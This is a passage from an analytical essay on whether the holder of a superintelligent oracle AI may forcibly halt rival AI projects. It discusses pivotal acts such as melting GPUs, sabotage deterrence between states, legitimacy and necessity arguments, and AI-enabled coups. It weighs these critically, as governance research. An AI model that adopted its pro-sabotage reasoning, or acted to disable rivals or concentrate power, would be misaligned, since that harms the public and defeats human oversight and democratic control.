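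Competitors would probably hear of the plan long before it threatened them physically. If a hundred employees know about it, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will do so that year. A competitor that hears of it may fear for the safety of its staff as well as its hardware.

Critch objects to AGI developers planning to build hardware-destroying technology, not to the technology itself. He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable runaway AI systems in an emergency, preferably ones that do less damage than explosives. In his view, the usual argument for a forcible act wrongly assumes that the first developer must do everything itself. Before it has AGI, the developer will probably have other surprising capabilities to show influential outsiders, who can then help regulate AGI.

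This criticism applies only in part to a holder that built its oracle for another purpose, such as medical research, and thought about its rivals only after it succeeded. It would not have hired people for an attack, but from the day it asked the oracle how to stop its rivals, it would face the same suspicion and the same pressure to hurry.

### Whether anything slower would arrive in time

The strongest replies to Critch came from people who agreed that the intention is harmful but thought the alternatives were hopeless. Wentworth gave the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments haven't banned it worldwide, despite many proposals to do so and frightening demonstrations of what it can do. He considers it a much easier case than AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and no giant industry depends on the research.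 So he asked why a demonstration by an AI company should lead governments to act together when these demonstrations didn't.

Another reader thought states might take AI more seriously than gain-of-function research, because an AI that could overthrow a government threatens the state itself, while the research mostly threatens individuals. Someone else replied that COVID-19 had badly strained the politics and economies of the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease would do far worse. The gain-of-function comparison shows that fear alone often fails to produce a ban, but not that a ban is impossible when the people who would have to sign it are themselves in danger.

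Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of aiming for a one-sided act without comparing them with those of the alternative. He thought that aiming for one raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react. If that means at least a hundredfold, and a one-sided attempt has a 50% chance of success, an attempt through governments has at most a 0.5% chance. Wentworth gave no calculation. Another participant, who found some truth in both positions, said he had never seen anyone add up the arguments properly.

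Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the preparation for it. Building a project capable of the act takes years, and the fear this causes in other laboratories is part of the project's effect on the world.

One reader offered a more modest defence of pivotal acts. He agreed that founding a company to commit one was probably a bad idea, but suggested a norm that good people who happen to be able to carry one out should do so. Somebody in that position would also have learned that powerful AI was arriving sooner than expected and that existing regulation hadn't stopped it. He thought the norm wouldn't necessarily speed up a race, because decent developers would be content for any other decent developer to win, and people who want to seize power don't follow norms anyway.

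This fits the oracle's holder well, but the norm would be more harmful than he suggests. Rivals can't tell which companies are decent, so if every careful company is known to accept the norm, each competitor has to assume that it will be attacked as soon as one of those companies succeeds. The reader's main worry was that somebody would act without being sure that their own AI was safe. He thought ordinary cost-benefit reasoning could handle this, and asked whether there was any reason to expect biased calculations. Critch describes a team under pressure to use its powers before others catch up, which is one reason to expect bias.

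### How one act becomes continuing rule

Even if the holder's attack destroyed its rivals' chips without killing anyone, the rivals would still have their researchers, their money and the knowledge of how to make chips. Governments that lost valuable property would regard the holder as an enemy and start to rebuild.

Rivals could recover quickly from the destruction of their chips. Suppose the number of chips doubles every year and better algorithms triple what developers can do with each one, so that effective computing power grows sixfold a year. If the holder destroys 90% of its rivals' chips but leaves the factories running, the rivals regain their original computing power in about 15 months. If it destroys 99%, they need about 31 months. If it also closes every chip factory for good, better algorithms alone make up for the 99% loss in a little over four years. These growth rates are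 only illustrative, and research would probably slow down without chips for experiments, but the holder still can't stop its rivals permanently by destroying hardware once.

State sabotage can damage a weapons programme without stopping it. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges in Iran around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium.

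Yudkowsky accepts that a temporary setback isn't enough. When someone in an online discussion proposed destroying every chip factory with nuclear weapons, he answered that people would rebuild the factories within a generation, or algorithms would improve until old chips were sufficient. Melting GPUs would be enough only if the machines that melted them stayed in place and prevented anyone from building new clusters. But chip designers would then study how the machines recognise GPUs and try to make chips that escape detection. Developers could also use ordinary processors, which can do much of the same work. To keep up, the holder would have to update its machines, widen the ban and watch for researchers evading it.

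Another reader of Critch's post went further, arguing that after the attack the team would need to defeat the world's armed forces or be destroyed by them. To stop society from collapsing, it would then have to become the government or persuade existing governments to follow its orders. An AI that could do all this safely didn't seem to him much easier to build than one that was safe in every respect, so he doubted that acting unilaterally was easier than convincing governments. Yudkowsky replied to a similar point that a team able to melt every GPU would also be able to make the further moves needed to keep its advantage. That may be true, but it implies a series of moves, each backed by force, with no obvious end.

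The holder would eventually need inspectors in chip factories, limits on research, and courts or similar bodies to settle disputes about what the limits cover. A treaty needs all of these too, so the holder would still have to build institutions if it used force. Those institutions would have to operate among people who had never agreed to them and had good reasons to hide things from them.

### Sabotage between states

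Governments may turn to sabotage whether or not anybody has a safe oracle. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a superpower would not let a rival turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance. The superpower would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project, and carry out the threat if necessary. A rival that lost control of its AI in the rush would be just as dangerous to its neighbours, which gives them a second reason to interfere.

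Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to turn this impulse into a stable standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would hold back because it expects the others to disable any project that goes too far. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power attacked because the other could destroy it in return. Wildeford discusses this parallel in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

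Critics doubt that states could tell when to act against a rival's AI project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing another country's progress is harder than the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal assumes. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the proposal requires a level of AI progress that outsiders can detect while there is still time to intervene. If the last stage before superintelligence takes a few weeks, there may be no such level.

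Barnett and Scher (2025), two MIRI researchers, add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security would have to fall within a narrow range, with each project secure enough to keep its AI from terrorists but open enough for foreign states to watch and sabotage it. They think that states can probably see and reach rival projects today, because training a leading system takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

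*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A government that has never heard of the arrangement, or thinks it is a bluff, will carry on with its AI project and provoke an attack. The paper also expects the standoff to be temporary, since better hardware and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to run. If the standoff did last several years, it might make AI more dangerous, because each state would want systems that strongly favour its own side and police its rivals, and such systems may be more inclined to seek power.

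The most serious objection is the risk of war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared subjugation. A state that attacks a data centre also can't be sure that the victim will retaliate only against data centres. But an open race makes war more likely too, as *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges.

Barnett and Scher compare the threat of sabotage with a US national project to gain control of AI development worldwide and with an internationally agreed halt. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements.

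| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. On these ratings, a standoff is safer than one country's bid for control, but no less likely to lead to war.

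### The holder as a target

The holder of a superintelligent oracle is a nearly ideal target for this kind of deterrence, because it has the lead that other states fear and is considering whether to use that lead against them. The oracle's safety won't reassure those states much, because they fear the holder.

They could also attack long before the lead runs out, because a government doesn't need a comparable AI to strike a data centre with the hackers and missiles it already has. A holder with a year's lead in AI might therefore be attacked only a few weeks after a foreign government learns about the oracle.

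Secrecy gives the holder some protection. Foreign governments can see a large data centre, but they can't easily tell from outside whether the system in it is answering customers or planning how to stop rival projects. But they may then have to guess, and a leaked memo about stopping rivals would lead them to assume the worst. Announcing the oracle would give them a clear reason to attack at once, unless the holder also offered them something, such as access to the oracle or the right to inspect the questions the holder asks it. Either would reduce their reason to attack and make a surprise attack by the holder much harder.

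The first danger to a team that acts against its rivals may come from its own government. Several readers of the GPU example expected the nearest government to arrest the team as soon as it acted, seize the AI, and use it for the government's own purposes. A company that planned to save the world from its rivals might therefore end up building a weapon for its government.

### Companies and states

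A company can reach computers in many countries, but it has no army, police or intelligence service, and it can't control territory after an attack. A state has all three. It may not need to sabotage rivals on its own soil, because it can pass a law or use emergency powers, as the American president does in *AI 2027*.

Employees who broke into a competitor's systems or destroyed its equipment would be breaking the law in most countries, and they could go to prison even if they had good reasons. Some employees asked to do this would refuse, and some would report the plan. State officials usually have more legal protection at home, but that doesn't settle whether an attack on a foreign project could ever be lawful.

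A government or a company could start a war by attacking a rival AI project, but a company could do so without any government having decided to. If an American company disabled a Chinese data centre, China would have to judge within hours whether Washington had ordered the attack. China might not believe a denial, particularly if the company sells AI to the Pentagon.

A state can also warn its rivals before it uses force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a later essay, Yudkowsky calls for an international ban on further increases in AI capabilities, with the great powers prepared to enforce it. If North Korea built a secret data centre with stolen chips, he would want them to demand that it shut down and, if diplomacy failed, to destroy it with conventional weapons. He stresses that they should make this completely clear in advance, because wars have started when leaders misread each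 other's warnings. He gives Hitler's invasion of Poland in 1939 and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as possible examples. A holder that depends on surprise can't warn its rivals, so they can't avoid the attack by changing their behaviour.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky argues that unlawful violence couldn't stop AI even if people were willing to use it. If someone ruined one AI company, the others would buy its share of the chips, and if one researcher disappeared, someone else would make the next discovery a few months later. Shutting down 5% of the research wouldn't save 5% of the people. His argument concerns people with ordinary means, and a superintelligent oracle might let its holder attack every project at once. But his premise is that a ban has to work everywhere and keep working, which a private holder would find hardest to achieve.

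A small country might be an option between a company and a great power. Yudkowsky said he couldn't see the owners or governments of the big AI laboratories knowingly going along with a deliberate pivotal act. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind making an emergency pact with Singapore. Another participant replied that larger governments would be tempted to seize the AI, and that Singapore would be under great pressure after destroying so much of other people's property. Someone suggested that a country allied with a power that can find and melt any object would be a less attractive target, but then Singapore would be safe only as long as it could keep threatening everyone else.

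### Signs that persuasion is turning into coercion

An outside judge, such as a regulator or an independent director, would want to notice a change from negotiation to sabotage before an attack. The best evidence would be a record of the questions the holder asks the AI. "What terms would this company accept?" fits a negotiation, while "Which of its losses would take longest to repair?" sounds more like preparation for sabotage. Even the second question isn't conclusive, because people who design treaties also need to know how fast a country could build chips or a data centre. Most other signs are inconclusive for similar reasons.

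| What an outsider might see | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|
| Questions about rivals' weaknesses replace questions about their interests | Work on treaty inspections |
| Offers come with short deadlines and vague warnings | The lead really is running out |
| A small sealed team reports only to the chief executive | Protection against theft |
| The company hires experts in attack, or builds equipment it doesn't sell | Testing its own defences |
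| Outside evaluators lose access | A recent leak |

The judge can test the innocent reasons by asking to see the work. A holder that is only improving its defences can show them to a trusted outsider who promises secrecy, while one that is planning a surprise has much more to lose from letting anyone look. The judge can also ask whether the sealed team would keep working if a rival accepted the holder's terms, agreeing to stop and admitting inspectors. If it would, the team is preparing for something other than the rival's refusal.

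A state's intentions are harder to infer, since armed forces routinely plan for wars that their governments don't intend to fight. The judge might learn more from how the government describes its demands. A government that wants a rival to comply has to tell it what would count as compliance. When the demands become impossible to meet, or change each time the rival meets one, the government has probably stopped trying to reach an agreement.

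## Who has the right to decide

Whether it would be good to stop rival AI projects is a separate question from whether the AI's holder has the right to stop them. A parliament can have the right to pass a foolish tax, and a stranger has no right to break into your house and throw away your cigarettes, even if doing so improves your health. Similarly, an outside judge could conclude that a holder's plan to disable its rivals would work and make the world safer, and still object that the holder has no right to carry it out.

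### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), David Estlund calls it a fallacy to think that people should rule just because they know what should be done. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. A surgeon knows far more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise can provide one.

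Estlund's argument depends on people who reasonably fail to recognise the experts. Suppose the pope really does have direct access to God's will. Atheists don't believe this, and it doesn't follow from his being right that he may force Catholic doctrine on them. Estlund ignores objections from outlooks that are crazy or vicious, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but he thinks objections from many mistaken outlooks can still block a justification.

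A holder with an oracle is in much the same position as that pope. A Chinese engineer can reasonably doubt what an American company says about its own machine, even if the machine is right. Because the expert is the oracle rather than the holder's directors, outsiders would have to accept that the oracle's judgment is better than theirs, that the directors asked it a sensible question, and that they are reporting the whole answer.

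A halt binds the holder's rivals, and also their customers, their governments and billions of bystanders, most of whom have ordinary reasons for doubt. The holder might argue that its rivals' objections don't count because anyone who would gamble with everyone's life to get rich is vicious. That could be true of some chief executives, but it isn't a reason to dismiss everyone else's objections.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that majorities boss people about just as experts would. Estlund replied in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that he had never denied that bosses could be legitimate. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan wrote that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's appeal to what is generally acceptable comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan's point is stronger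 when the experts are trying to prevent extinction, since a badly informed majority could vote for a policy that kills everyone.

Estlund argues that a decision binds people when it comes from a procedure that reasonable people can accept and that does better than chance. A majority's size isn't enough, and neither is fairness, since a coin toss is also fair and nobody would accept it as a replacement for elections. His model is the jury. If a jury convicts an innocent man after a proper trial, the jailer still has a duty to keep him locked up. A vigilante who punishes someone the jury acquitted acts wrongly, even if the person was guilty. By this standard, a holder that attacks its rivals on its oracle's advice acts wrongly for the same reason as the vigilante, even if its information is very good.

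But refusing to agree might not free rivals from every obligation. Estlund gives the example of someone who has had a lot of help from a friend and wrongly refuses to help clean the friend's garage. He thinks this person may have a duty to follow the friend's directions anyway, because refusing was wrong. A rival that wrongly rejects a fair agreement to stop might likewise have a duty to follow it. But Estlund adds that the friend may not use force to get the garage cleaned, so this argument wouldn't permit sabotage.

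### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives expertise a much larger role. *The Problem of Authority* revises and defends his "service conception", which justifies an authority by what it does for the people under it. Roughly, you have a duty to obey an authority when following it would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than using your own judgement would. It must also be more important to get the matter right than to decide it for yourself. And the authority must base its orders mainly on your reasons, rather than its own.

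*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member may not care about the toys, but she wants a well-run marina. She does better to follow the board than to make her own rules, and she loses little by not deciding the matter herself.

A rival's staff already have overwhelming reason not to kill themselves and everyone else. If the oracle can tell a safe training run from a deadly one and they can't, they would do better to obey it. Choosing their own training runs is also hardly essential to a free life. So the oracle's holder might well have authority to forbid a deadly run.

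Authority to stop rival AI projects wouldn't by itself let the AI's holder tell people how to share the wealth from AI or what kind of society to build, because it matters much more that people decide those things for themselves. The holder would also have no authority to issue an order designed to protect its market share, even if the order happened to make everyone safer.

A holder that keeps its reasons secret has a bigger problem. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes Raz as saying that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Subjects needn't have investigated, but an investigation as thorough as the matter deserves must be able to show them that the authority meets the conditions for legitimacy. Kirby finds Raz inconsistent about whether subjects must also believe that it does, since other parts of Raz's work seem to let a government have authority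 over people who don't.

If the holder's authority doesn't depend on rivals believing the oracle's warning, a holder whose oracle is right could have authority over rivals who have every reason to think the warning is a lie. If it does, the holder has no authority until the rivals can check the warning. For a decision about everyone's survival, they would need to test the oracle, read the questions and answers, and repeat the experiments behind the warning. The holder may refuse because the rivals could copy the oracle. Refusing might be good security policy, but the rivals then couldn't know the facts that would give them a duty to obey.

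If the holder instead published a warning that people could verify without trusting the oracle, its rivals would have their own reasons to stop, and the holder would hardly need authority over them. Raz's theory best supports the holder's claim to authority when the oracle gives answers that others can't work out themselves but can still be confident are correct. They might have that confidence in an oracle with a long public record of correct predictions about training runs, but they wouldn't have it in one that has just emerged from a secret project.

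Placani doubts that people can often know that an authority passes Raz's tests. They may have good reason to treat it as legitimate without having reason to believe that it is. There may also be no common scale for weighing a better decision against the value of people deciding for themselves. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* argues that democratic decisions bind people partly because of the morality of the procedure, which Raz's theory does not accommodate. Stopping a rival's project would override such a decision wherever an elected government had permitted the project.

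Estlund and Raz both discuss the authority to give commands. Such authority could oblige a rival to stop when the holder orders it to, but it wouldn't justify destroying the rival's chips overnight without warning, because the rival would have had no order to obey. The holder needs a separate argument for using force.

### The argument from emergency

Suppose a rival will start a training run in nine days, and the oracle predicts that the run will probably kill everyone. Every test the holder can perform supports the prediction. The rival's government has seen the evidence and doesn't believe it. No court has jurisdiction, and no international body can reach a decision in time. The holder can prevent the run by disabling the power supply to an empty building, with almost no risk to anyone, but it would have to act without permission.

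It would be hard to blame the holder for acting. A passer-by may smash a window to rescue a child from a fire, and surgeons operate on unconscious patients who can't consent. Doing nothing would also impose a decision on eight billion people, since the holder would be letting them die when it could save them.

The rival has no mandate to endanger people either. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) points out that a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk from a superintelligence. Any complaint she had against the holder for saving her without asking would be far weaker than her complaint against the people who endangered her. The paper also says that if only drastic measures can prevent a catastrophe, good policy should ensure that somebody takes them in time.

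Even Estlund's view leaves the AI's holder some room to act. He thinks private punishment is wrong where there is an adequate public system of justice, but that some of it would be permissible where there isn't. The world has no adequate public system for stopping dangerous AI projects.

Few real cases would be this clear, and people often claim an emergency when they want to break a rule. The UN's International Law Commission therefore set strict conditions on pleas of necessity in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state must face a grave and imminent peril and have no other way to protect an essential interest. It must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states it acts against. It can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, and necessity never excuses aggression.

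These rules apply to states, but the reasons for them apply to companies too. Most holders would know only that a rival was some months behind, not that it would start a deadly run next week. They would also have to show that evidence, payment and a public warning couldn't stop the rival. A holder that had spent years racing its rivals would have helped create the emergency. The passer-by who rescues the child leaves the house afterwards, whereas the holder would remain in a position to abuse its power.

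### Force against a danger that hasn't arrived

A holder that attacks months before a rival becomes dangerous is using preventive force. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) defines this as military action in anticipation of harm that is neither happening nor imminent. An attack usually counts as imminent if missiles are already in the air, or if an enemy has mobilised its forces with apparently aggressive intent. A company that has ordered chips for next year has done nothing comparable, although the holder could argue that there may be no later warning of a dangerous training run.

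The UN Charter prohibits states from using force to settle disputes, except in self-defence against an armed attack or in response to threats to international peace and security (Fabre 2024, *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts*). Training an AI isn't an armed attack. Buchanan and Keohane, like most legal authorities, consider preventive force illegal unless the Security Council authorises it. The United States and China, the countries most likely to host leading AI projects, can each veto that authorisation.

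Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto in the UN Security Council to a fuse in an electrical circuit. The veto stops the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict, because trying to act could be more dangerous than doing nothing. An attack on a nuclear power's main AI project could carry the same danger, so the veto would be a safeguard there too, even though the holder of the superintelligent AI would naturally see it as a defect.

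In 1981 Israel used preventive force against Iraq, bombing the Osirak nuclear reactor because it feared the reactor would produce weapons. According to *The Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005), the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strike as a violation of the UN Charter. An attack on a data centre that might someday train a dangerous AI would be similar, and the holder of the question-answering AI should expect similar condemnation.

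The American government's main justification for invading Iraq in 2003 was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but the invading forces found no stockpiles of them. A superintelligent oracle might be much better than an intelligence agency at judging such threats. Other governments, however, would again hear a powerful actor claim secret knowledge of a terrible danger.

Fabre says that force is justified only if the facts warrant it and the person using it has evidence that they do. An answer from a well-tested oracle might count as evidence for its holder, but a lucky guess wouldn't, even if the rival was dangerous. She also takes seriously the possibility that states should refrain from force even against the gravest threats to peace, partly because leaders have to decide under so much uncertainty.

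Buchanan and Keohane would permit preventive force under rules that hold both its supporters and its opponents accountable. A state that wanted to attack would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree to let an impartial body examine its claims and conduct afterwards. If that body found the attack unjustified, the state would face penalties. States that had opposed a justified attack could face penalties too. A powerful state could place assets in escrow beforehand to ensure that it paid any compensation it owed, as in the agreements that ended the US–Iran hostage crisis in 1981.

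A holder could do much of this quickly. It could publish its evidence within a week, deposit some of its shares and promise to admit investigators, but it would then lose the advantage of surprise. Waiting for more certainty about a rival also has a drawback. Buchanan and Keohane note that Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but that by then it was harder to stop. A holder faces the same tradeoff over months rather than years.

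Buchanan and Keohane originally wanted to let a state take its case to a coalition of democracies if the Security Council blocked its attack, but they later grew more sceptical of that idea. Their *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* explores arrangements in which states agree beforehand to outside intervention under certain conditions. AI developers and their governments could make a similar commitment, naming the kinds of training run that others would be allowed to stop and who would stop them. They would find this easiest to negotiate before anyone knew which of them would be ahead. If an oracle's holder later enforced the agreement, it would have its rivals' prior consent.

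### When several actors could each act alone

In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it would be too dangerous to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about acting.

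Suppose a halt would be harmful, and five actors could each impose one. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good, independently of the others. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one imposes the harmful halt. With twenty actors, that chance would be about 88%.

This applies even to a holder that is the only one with an oracle, because the five actors needn't have the power at the same time. If the first holder decides against a halt, each later holder can reconsider the question when it catches up, so five holders in a row produce the same 41% as five at once.

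The calculation changes if the actors share their errors. Five companies might consult copies of the same oracle, or different oracles that learned the same mistake from similar training data. The table shows the chance that a harmful halt goes ahead under three voting rules. Each actor still has a 10% chance of error. In the middle column, half of that 10% comes from a shared mistake that misleads all five actors, and the rest of their errors are independent.

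| Approval needed | Independent errors | Half of each actor's risk shared | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

Shared errors make it less likely that somebody acts alone, but they also make voting much less useful. If five boards follow the same oracle and it is wrong, all five may attack at the same time. A group that relies on voting to prevent mistakes should therefore include people who form a judgement before they see the oracle's answer.

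Other actors' restraint is also evidence against a halt. Suppose a halt is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each of five actors judges correctly 90% of the time. An actor who thinks a halt is good, and knows nothing about the others' opinions, should be 90% confident. If it then learns that the other four independently looked at the same question and decided against a halt, its confidence should fall to about 0.1%. The holder of a superintelligent oracle may be a much better judge than the other four, in which case it should give their opinions less weight. But the holder needs better evidence that it is a better judge than the oracle's assurance.

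Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone, for example by discussing the decision with the others or deferring to the group. But deferring to the group can also block a good halt. If five actors each have an independent 90% chance of recognising that a halt is good, a rule of unanimity blocks it 41% of the time, while a simple majority approves it 99% of the time. The nine-tenths vote that Armstrong and colleagues propose for questions to an oracle would require unanimity among five voters. The case for strict rules therefore depends on a harmful halt being much worse than a missed good one, which someone who expects rivals to kill everyone would deny.

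### What the public has approved

Many people want some kind of halt. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed about 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development.

YouGov polled more than 2,000 British adults in January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI. Sixty per cent favoured a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans. Just 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation.

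The American figure includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe and people who would never accept it. A holder could try to claim the first group's support because it has a safe oracle and its rivals don't, but it would have built the oracle before the public could judge the proof of its safety. The second group wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, and the holder would have built it anyway. A ban like the one many respondents wanted might have stopped the holder before it stopped any rival.

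These questions were about whether AI development should go ahead, not whether one company should be able to stop the others or use sabotage to do so. Someone can want the police to close an illegal factory without wanting a competitor to burn it down. The 9% figure suggests that many people would object strongly to a company's directors acting as the enforcers, although that question was about regulation, not an emergency.

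The samples are also too narrow to show global consent, because a halt would bind everyone and Americans and Britons make up about 5% of the world's population. People in China might support a halt agreed by treaty but reject one that an American company imposed by force. A more useful poll would specify who would impose the halt and how, explain the risk of war, and ask people in several countries whether they would still approve if the AI's holder belonged to a rival power. Even a favourable result would give weak authorisation, because respondents can't question the holder, hear the other side or later withdraw their consent.

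### What a fair process would need

Bostrom and colleagues give three requirements for the process of governing superintelligence. The people or institutions in charge need unusual wisdom and technical understanding. They must be able to decide quickly and carry out their decisions worldwide. They must also be able to adapt laws and norms to a radically new situation.

The list omits consent and accountability, although Bostrom and colleagues discuss both as widely valued principles that AI could undermine. A holder of the AI might still think the list describes it perfectly, because it has the best adviser in the world, can act in days and isn't bound by old habits. Bostrom and colleagues say society may have to abandon some established principles, reinterpret others and protect others with more vigilance than usual, but they don't say that the AI's holder should choose which ones to abandon.

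They also suggest slowing AI development enough for ordinary procedures to keep up, as an alternative to rapid decisions. This supports a short pause while other people decide what to do, rather than a permanent halt on the holder's terms.

A very persuasive AI could manipulate people into agreeing, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the other party had a qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian approved the deal. For their consent to a halt to count, rivals and governments would need AI advisers that the holder doesn't control. This is difficult when only the holder has a superintelligence, because a weaker system may not notice if the oracle is manipulating people.

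Political participation is useful partly because it brings in information and partly because it ensures that decisions reflect many people's interests. A superintelligent AI might be able to gather the information and work out what people want without asking them. If so, Bostrom and colleagues say, people might come to see a desire to participate as quaint, or might still value participation for its own sake. This possibility is weak support for letting the AI's holder decide for everyone, because the holder could ignore the AI's findings about what people want, and the public would have only the holder's word that it had followed them.

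Fairness also requires some compensation. Bostrom and colleagues think that everyone exposed to the risk from superintelligence should share in the benefits if it goes well. The same argument applies to stopping a rival's project. A patient might die while waiting for a drug that the rival's AI would have discovered, so an oracle's holder who stops the rival should use the oracle to help that patient if it can.

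An international panel could meet many of these requirements. Its members would come from countries with different interests and have their own technical staff. They would hear from the rival as well as the holder, read the full record of questions to the oracle, and have the power to say no. If they needed more time, they could order a thirty-day pause in the disputed training run, as courts issue temporary injunctions. Governments would have to create the panel in advance and agree to enforce its orders, because a holder couldn't arrange this in the last weeks of its lead.

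The panel could still reject a halt that was necessary. On Estlund's view, the holder should normally accept this, just as the jailer accepts a mistaken verdict. But he also thinks that even a good procedure can't make every mistake binding, and a decision that would kill everyone is surely beyond the limit. If the holder overrode the panel for this reason, it would be relying on its own judgement that the limit had been reached, which the panel was supposed to check.

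## The power left in the holder's hands

A successful halt stops every project that could have built an AI to match the holder's. Those projects were dangerous, but they also limited what the holder could get away with. If a company used its oracle to rig an election while a competitor was six months behind, the competitor might soon have an AI that could find the evidence, and would have a strong incentive to publish it. After a halt, nobody outside the company would have an AI capable of finding that evidence.

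According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), states, companies and branches of government can keep each other in check only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. An oracle helps its holder only with the thinking. It has no soldiers or inspectors, so a court can still rule against the holder and the police can still refuse the holder's orders. But a holder that has just stopped every rival in the world has shown that it can carry out a very large plan.

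How much power remains depends on how the holder achieved the halt. If governments agreed to it by treaty, they run the inspections and keep their armies, and the holder has an extremely good adviser. A holder that used sabotage has a proven way to disable data centres, which it could also use against a bank or a defence ministry. Somebody also has to decide which computers break the rules. If the holder decides, it can use an alleged violation as a pretext to act against the data centre that hosts a hostile newspaper.

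*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone doesn't show that catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That is a fair demand, but someone worried about the holder of an oracle can largely meet it.

### A safe oracle with a dangerous owner

Restricting an AI to answering questions is meant to protect people from the AI, not from its operator. Bostrom warns that even an oracle that works exactly as intended would give its operator immense power, which might be illegitimate and which the operator might not use for the common good. He thinks it could give the operator a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. The operator can't easily avoid this by building a weaker oracle, because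 one that could stop every determined rival could probably also help its operator dominate everyone else.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that a safe oracle should be much easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own. Communists, libertarians and neo-Nazis would disagree about what an autonomous AI should value, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. Hitler and Gandhi could use the same specification. This makes the engineers' job easier, but it also means that knowing an oracle is safe can't reassure anyone about its owner's aims.

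Bostrom compares the oracle on this point with a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-range goals on its own. A sovereign's builders could design it to give no person or group special influence over the outcome, and to resist later attempts to change its goals. They could even tell it to do whatever is fairest, without knowing in advance what that would involve. *Superintelligence 15* lists dependence on a single human among the reasons it isn't obvious how these designs rank in safety.

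An oracle depends on its holder's judgement every time someone asks it a question, whereas a sovereign depends on its builders' judgement only when they choose its goals. But a mistake in a sovereign's goals could be permanent, while a bad holder will eventually die. The holder may not have the option of building a sovereign anyway. One reason to build an oracle is that nobody knows how to give an AI good goals, and building a sovereign without that knowledge would be reckless.

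### From advice to control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. In passages that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, it warns that a few company executives or government officials could end up controlling the most capable systems. In the extreme case, one person would have millions of superintelligent AIs helping them seize power. Exclusive access would also strengthen older methods of taking power, because the AI could advise on political strategy, write propaganda and find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

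An oracle could help with these older methods directly, since the help consists of text. Suppose a president who has lost an election wants to stay in office. He asks the oracle which forgotten statute would let him postpone the handover, which judge would hear the challenge, and what would persuade her. He could ask human lawyers the same questions today, but his opponents have lawyers who are just as good, whereas after a halt to rival AI projects they would have nothing as good as the oracle.

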